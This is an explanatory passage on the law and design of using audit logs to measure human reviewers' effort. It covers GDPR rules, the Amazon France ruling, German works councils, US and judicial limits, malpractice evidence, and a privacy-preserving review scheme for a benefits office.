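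### Reusing a log under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, an employer that wants to use data for a new purpose must assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. It has to consider how closely the two are linked, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards it can offer. Under this test, it is fairly easy to defend counting how many letters an office leaves unopened, but much harder to defend dismissing a caseworker based on a security log she had never heard of.

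The employer also needs a lawful basis, which is one of the grounds the GDPR gives for using personal data. Consent rarely works, because an employee cannot freely refuse her employer. Companies tend to rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The interest must be real, the data must be necessary to it, and the employees' own interests must not outweigh it. A public body such as the benefits office cannot use that ground for its official tasks and must rely on a task that the law gives it.

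Finally, under the principle of data minimisation, the employer may collect no more data than the purpose requires. An analyst can calculate dozens of durations from one log, so this principle probably limits the analysis of review effort more than any other.

### Amazon's 1.25-second flag

The most relevant case concerns Amazon France Logistique, whose warehouse workers carry scanners that record each item they handle. The company used the scans to produce indicators of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. CNIL, the French data protection authority, inspected two warehouses in November 2019 and fined the company €32 million in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the authority accepted the need for scanners but considered three of the indicators unlawful.

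Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025 the court accepted all three indicators and cut the fine to €15 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land, which quotes the ruling at length.

| Indicator | CNIL's objection in 2023 | The court's answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" flags an item stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | It monitors every storage action to the second and can attach an error to it | It covers one of four main tasks, helps to find storage errors and does not make anyone work faster |
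| "Idle time" flags a scanner unused for ten minutes or more | Workers might have to justify any interruption | It ignores shorter pauses and does not govern legal breaks |
| "Latency" flags shorter interruptions, which CNIL put at one to ten minutes | The same | It covers only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks |

The disagreement was partly about facts. CNIL saw the last two indicators as a way to watch every pause in a worker's day, while the court found that Amazon calculated them only in limited circumstances. CNIL and the court weighed the same facts differently on the first indicator. The court held that the flag marks a "particularly short, possibly abnormal, interval of time" so that somebody can find and correct a mistake.

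A time floor likewise flags quick work without pushing anyone to hurry, so the ruling helps an employer that wants to use one. The argument would be weaker for an office that also set caseworkers a daily target for refusals, because the office would be causing the haste it flagged. Speed is also less closely linked to error in reviewing than in stacking shelves, since a caseworker may recognise a duplicate at a glance.

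Active time is more open to challenge than a minimum-time test. The analyst has to collect every pause a caseworker makes to calculate active time with a 45-second cutoff, whereas the court accepted Amazon's idle-time indicator partly because it disregards pauses of less than ten minutes. Checking only whether the medical letter was open for at least 23 seconds requires far less data about the rest of the caseworker's day.

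The court upheld CNIL's objection to Amazon storing all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days. Amazon said it needed them to coach and reassign workers, plan shifts and assess performance, but it did not show why it had to keep each indicator that long. The court called this serious negligence. CNIL had suggested that supervisors could manage with live data and a selection of weekly totals. The ruling does not bar employers from keeping an indicator for longer than 31 days if they can justify it.

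Amazon did not contest CNIL's other findings. Until April 2020, it had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. It had also given staff and visitors too little information about video surveillance, and several people shared one account with a weak password for the video software. CNIL noted that the shared account made it harder to trace who had done what. The presence test fails for the same reason in an office where caseworkers share a login.

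A French ruling about warehouses does not bind courts in other countries, and the Conseil d'État declined to send questions to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answers would have applied across the Union. The administrative court in Hanover, Germany, had already been more lenient with Amazon in February 2023, when it let the company keep collecting minute-by-minute performance data at its Winsen warehouse despite a ban by the regional data protection authority.

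### Works councils in Germany

German employees also have the protection of works councils, which they elect to represent them within a company. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to cover any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An electronic file system that records who opened each document easily meets that test. If the employer and the council cannot agree on its use, a conciliation committee decides.

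Even that committee cannot approve everything. In April 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down such a committee's decision to introduce a "workload statistic" in an insurer's claims offices. Software would have recorded and evaluated the individual steps of claims staff's work throughout their working time. The court considered this a serious intrusion on their personal rights, which the insurer's interest in the figures did not outweigh.

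These employees did much the same work as the reviewers at Cigna, so the ruling is a closer guide to office review than the warehouse cases are. The ruling leaves room for a narrower check, such as whether a reviewer opened the file before refusing a claim, but it would be hard to reconcile with a dashboard that showed each person's active time all day.

### Weaker limits in the United States

American employers can generally monitor what staff do on company systems. The main federal statute on electronic communications has exceptions for business use and for consent, which employers usually obtain through a policy that staff accept when they are hired. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring, but these rules do not limit what an employer may measure. California goes further and gives employees of larger companies rights over their personal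 data. A unionised employer may also have to bargain before it introduces new monitoring.

HIPAA protects the patients recorded in a hospital's audit log much more than the doctors. A hospital may use patients' information without their permission for "health care operations", which include evaluating practitioners' performance. It can therefore use the log to time its doctors, provided that it limits the patient data to the minimum necessary, and HIPAA gives the doctors no right to object.

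### Judges as reviewers

Timing judges raises a separate problem, because a government that can reward or punish judges for their speed can influence their decisions. The Utah judiciary objected to the warrant study's method and accuracy, but a court system could also object to this influence if another branch of government wanted to use the timestamps against individual judges.

In 2012 the president of the higher regional court in Karlsruhe, Germany, admonished a judge there for completing far fewer cases than his colleagues. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that a court president may in principle compare a judge's output with the average. Supervision violates judicial independence if it amounts to demanding that judges take on more cases than they can handle properly. By the same reasoning, a president could probably tell a judge that he approves warrants unusually fast,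 but not how to decide them.

France went much further in 2019, when it banned reusing judges' names from published decisions to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. A similar rule for warrants would let researchers study a whole court but not name its fastest judge. Utah's judiciary could keep the data on individual judges and publish totals.

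### Audit logs in malpractice suits

Lawyers have used audit logs against clinicians for much longer than researchers have used them to study reviews. In a malpractice suit, the log can show when a doctor opened a test result, who was viewing the record while the patient deteriorated, and whether anyone wrote or changed a note after the harm occurred.

System logs can be decisive evidence in court. In January 2000 a jury convicted the English family doctor Harold Shipman of murdering 15 patients. He had added false symptoms to some of their records and backdated the entries so that the deaths would look natural, but his practice's software had stored the real time of each entry.

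American courts decide whether a patient may have the log during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material. Hospitals tend to argue that the log adds nothing to the medical record, that extracting it is a burden, or that the patient is searching for grounds for a claim. In *Vargas v. Lee*, a New York case about care after surgery, the trial judge refused the request. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2019 because the log was likely to lead to information about the patient's care. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital*, a New York trial court ordered disclosure in 2016 in a case where one question was how involved the supervising emergency doctor had been. Requests are most likely to succeed when they are limited to one patient and a short period and are tied to a question that the chart leaves open.

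Getting the log admitted at trial is usually the easier step. Since December 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, so the hospital's engineer doesn't have to testify unless the other side raises a real objection. The certificate covers whether the system recorded events correctly, and the parties can still dispute what the events mean.

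An invented case illustrates how a doctor can be misjudged. A hospital patient has a dangerously high potassium level, and the family sues over the delay in treatment.

| Time | What the log records | What happened on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Laboratory posts the result | The laboratory also telephones the nurse |
| 14:06 | No row | The nurse tells the doctor, who orders treatment aloud |
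| 16:40 | Doctor opens the result | The patient is stable and the doctor starts her paperwork |
| 16:44 | Doctor enters the order | The nurse gave the drug more than two hours earlier |

Someone who read only the log would conclude that the doctor ignored the result for 2 hours and 38 minutes and then tried to cover it up. To challenge that, her lawyer would need the telephone records, the nurse's evidence and the drug cabinet's log. The times could also mislead. If the software stores them in UTC, the international standard, a result that arrived at 14:02 by the ward clock on a summer day in New York would appear in the log at 18:02.

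The opposite error can also harm a doctor. Suppose she had opened the result for two seconds at 14:03 while looking for something else. An analyst of review effort would say that she had not read it, but the family's lawyer could argue that she knew about the potassium from 14:03. Neither inference is safe without evidence of what was on the screen.

The British Post Office scandal shows the risk of trusting such records. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran post offices were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, largely because the Horizon computer system showed money missing from their branches. The system had faults, but English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the accused had little access to data that could have provided that evidence. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions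 in 2024. A reviewer accused on the basis of a log therefore needs to see the raw log entries and the system's fault records as well as the employer's summary.

### When an official did not read the file

American courts have been reluctant to examine how much an official read. In 1936 the Supreme Court heard a complaint that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed livestock dealers' fees without hearing or reading the evidence. It held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift it first. By the time the case returned in 1941, the dealers' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about what he had studied. The Court said this should never have happened, and compared the Secretary to a judge, who cannot be questioned in this way about his mental processes.

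Later courts have made exceptions where there is strong evidence of bad faith, but speed alone has seldom been enough. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to question the head of the Food and Drug Administration, who had issued complicated regulations 13 days after taking office. The Arizona judge took a similar approach in the ruling on ballot signatures.

An event log avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to question the official. A log entry showing that he never opened the file is evidence of his actions rather than his reasoning. Courts have not settled whether that distinction is enough to avoid the 1941 rule, and a government agency would probably argue that a request for its officials' reading times is still an inquiry into their reasoning.

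### Two legitimate interests

A person affected by a decision needs some proof that the review took place. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* recounts that in 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint led to the Dutch fine of August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber had not warned the drivers, and persistently low ratings could end a driver's access permanently. A driver in that position cannot see whether anybody looked at his case and can find out only from the company's records.

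Reviewers have an equally serious interest in not being timed by the second. CNIL found that Amazon's system put warehouse workers under continuous pressure. Reviewers timed this way may avoid difficult files or game the measure, so the timing can also harm the people the review protects.

A claimant's need for evidence and a caseworker's privacy conflict less than they seem to. The claimant needs to know whether someone other than the person who wrote the refusal opened his medical letter before confirming the decision. The tests for presence, coverage, order and independence can establish this from a few log rows about his own case, without data on the caseworker's pauses, daily total or rank among colleagues.

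The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in June 2023. A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who had also worked there, wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked. He could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and only after the bank had taken the employees' own rights into account.

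### A design that serves both

The benefits office could start by writing down its purpose, for example "to find out whether caseworkers can and do read the documents before confirming a refusal, and to correct whatever prevents it". The statement should also rule out using the logs for pay, ranking or attendance. The office then consults its staff representatives, assesses the privacy risks, as the GDPR usually requires for systematic monitoring, and tells caseworkers what the log records. It has to do all of this before first extracting log data, because a purpose written afterwards looks like an excuse.

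The analyst next extracts only the log rows between the opening and confirmation of each refusal, and replaces the names of caseworkers and claimants with codes. Someone outside the line of management, such as the data protection officer, holds the key to the codes.

The first results should describe teams rather than individual reviewers. A manager might learn that 12% of one team's refusals went out before anyone opened the letter, and that the figure doubles at the end of the month. Managers can often act on this alone, because the remedy is more staff or a better screen.

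Team figures can still reveal one person's results. Suppose ten caseworkers confirm 50 refusals each in March, and 60 of the 500 fail the test. In April one of them is on leave, and the other nine confirm 450 refusals, of which 18 fail. If the nine worked as before, the absent caseworker accounted for 42 of the 60 failures in March, and everyone in the office knows who was away. Reporting figures for larger groups over longer periods makes this subtraction harder.

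If a team's figure stays high after managers have dealt with the workload, a second person carries out a blind check of a random sample of its decisions, judging whether each refusal was right before looking at the log rows for that case. The office should fix in advance what result justifies the next step, such as three refusals from the same coded caseworker in which nobody had opened a required letter. The next step should not depend only on wrong outcomes, since a claimant whose refusal happened to be correct was also entitled to a review.

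The holder of the key identifies the caseworker only at that point, and only for the cases in question. The caseworker sees the rows, has time to check them against her own notes, and explains what she did before anyone reaches a conclusion. A manager with the authority to accept her explanation must make the decision. If software suspended caseworkers whenever their number of flags passed a limit, the office would be treating them as Uber treated its drivers, and Article 22 would protect them too.

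The office can delete most of the data quickly if it separates the proof of each review from the timing of each reviewer:

| Data | Who can see it | How long the office keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents the reviewer opened before the decision | The claimant and the appeal body, normally without the reviewer's name | Until the time for appeal has passed |
| Coded rows with times | The analyst | Until the analyst has checked that month's figures |
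| The key to the codes | The data protection officer | As long as the coded rows |
| Team totals | Managers and staff | Several years, to show trends |

Amazon discovered that each kind of data needs a reason for its retention period. The office must keep the relevant rows beyond that period if it expects a lawsuit over a decision, and the AI Act's six-month minimum will apply to the logs of any AI system that drafted the refusal. Hospitals have another reason to plan ahead, because patients who sue could use a list of doctors' suspected nominal reviews as evidence. State laws often protect documents that a hospital creates for formal peer review, but generally not the underlying log.

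If the office deletes rows early, the analyst cannot recalculate past figures after a software update, though the office can keep the rows from scripted test reviews indefinitely because they describe no real caseworker or claimant. Early deletion is a bigger problem when a caseworker has approved files unread for a year in a team whose overall figures look normal. The sampled check might never cover her, and by the time a claimant complains, only the record of which documents she opened would remain.
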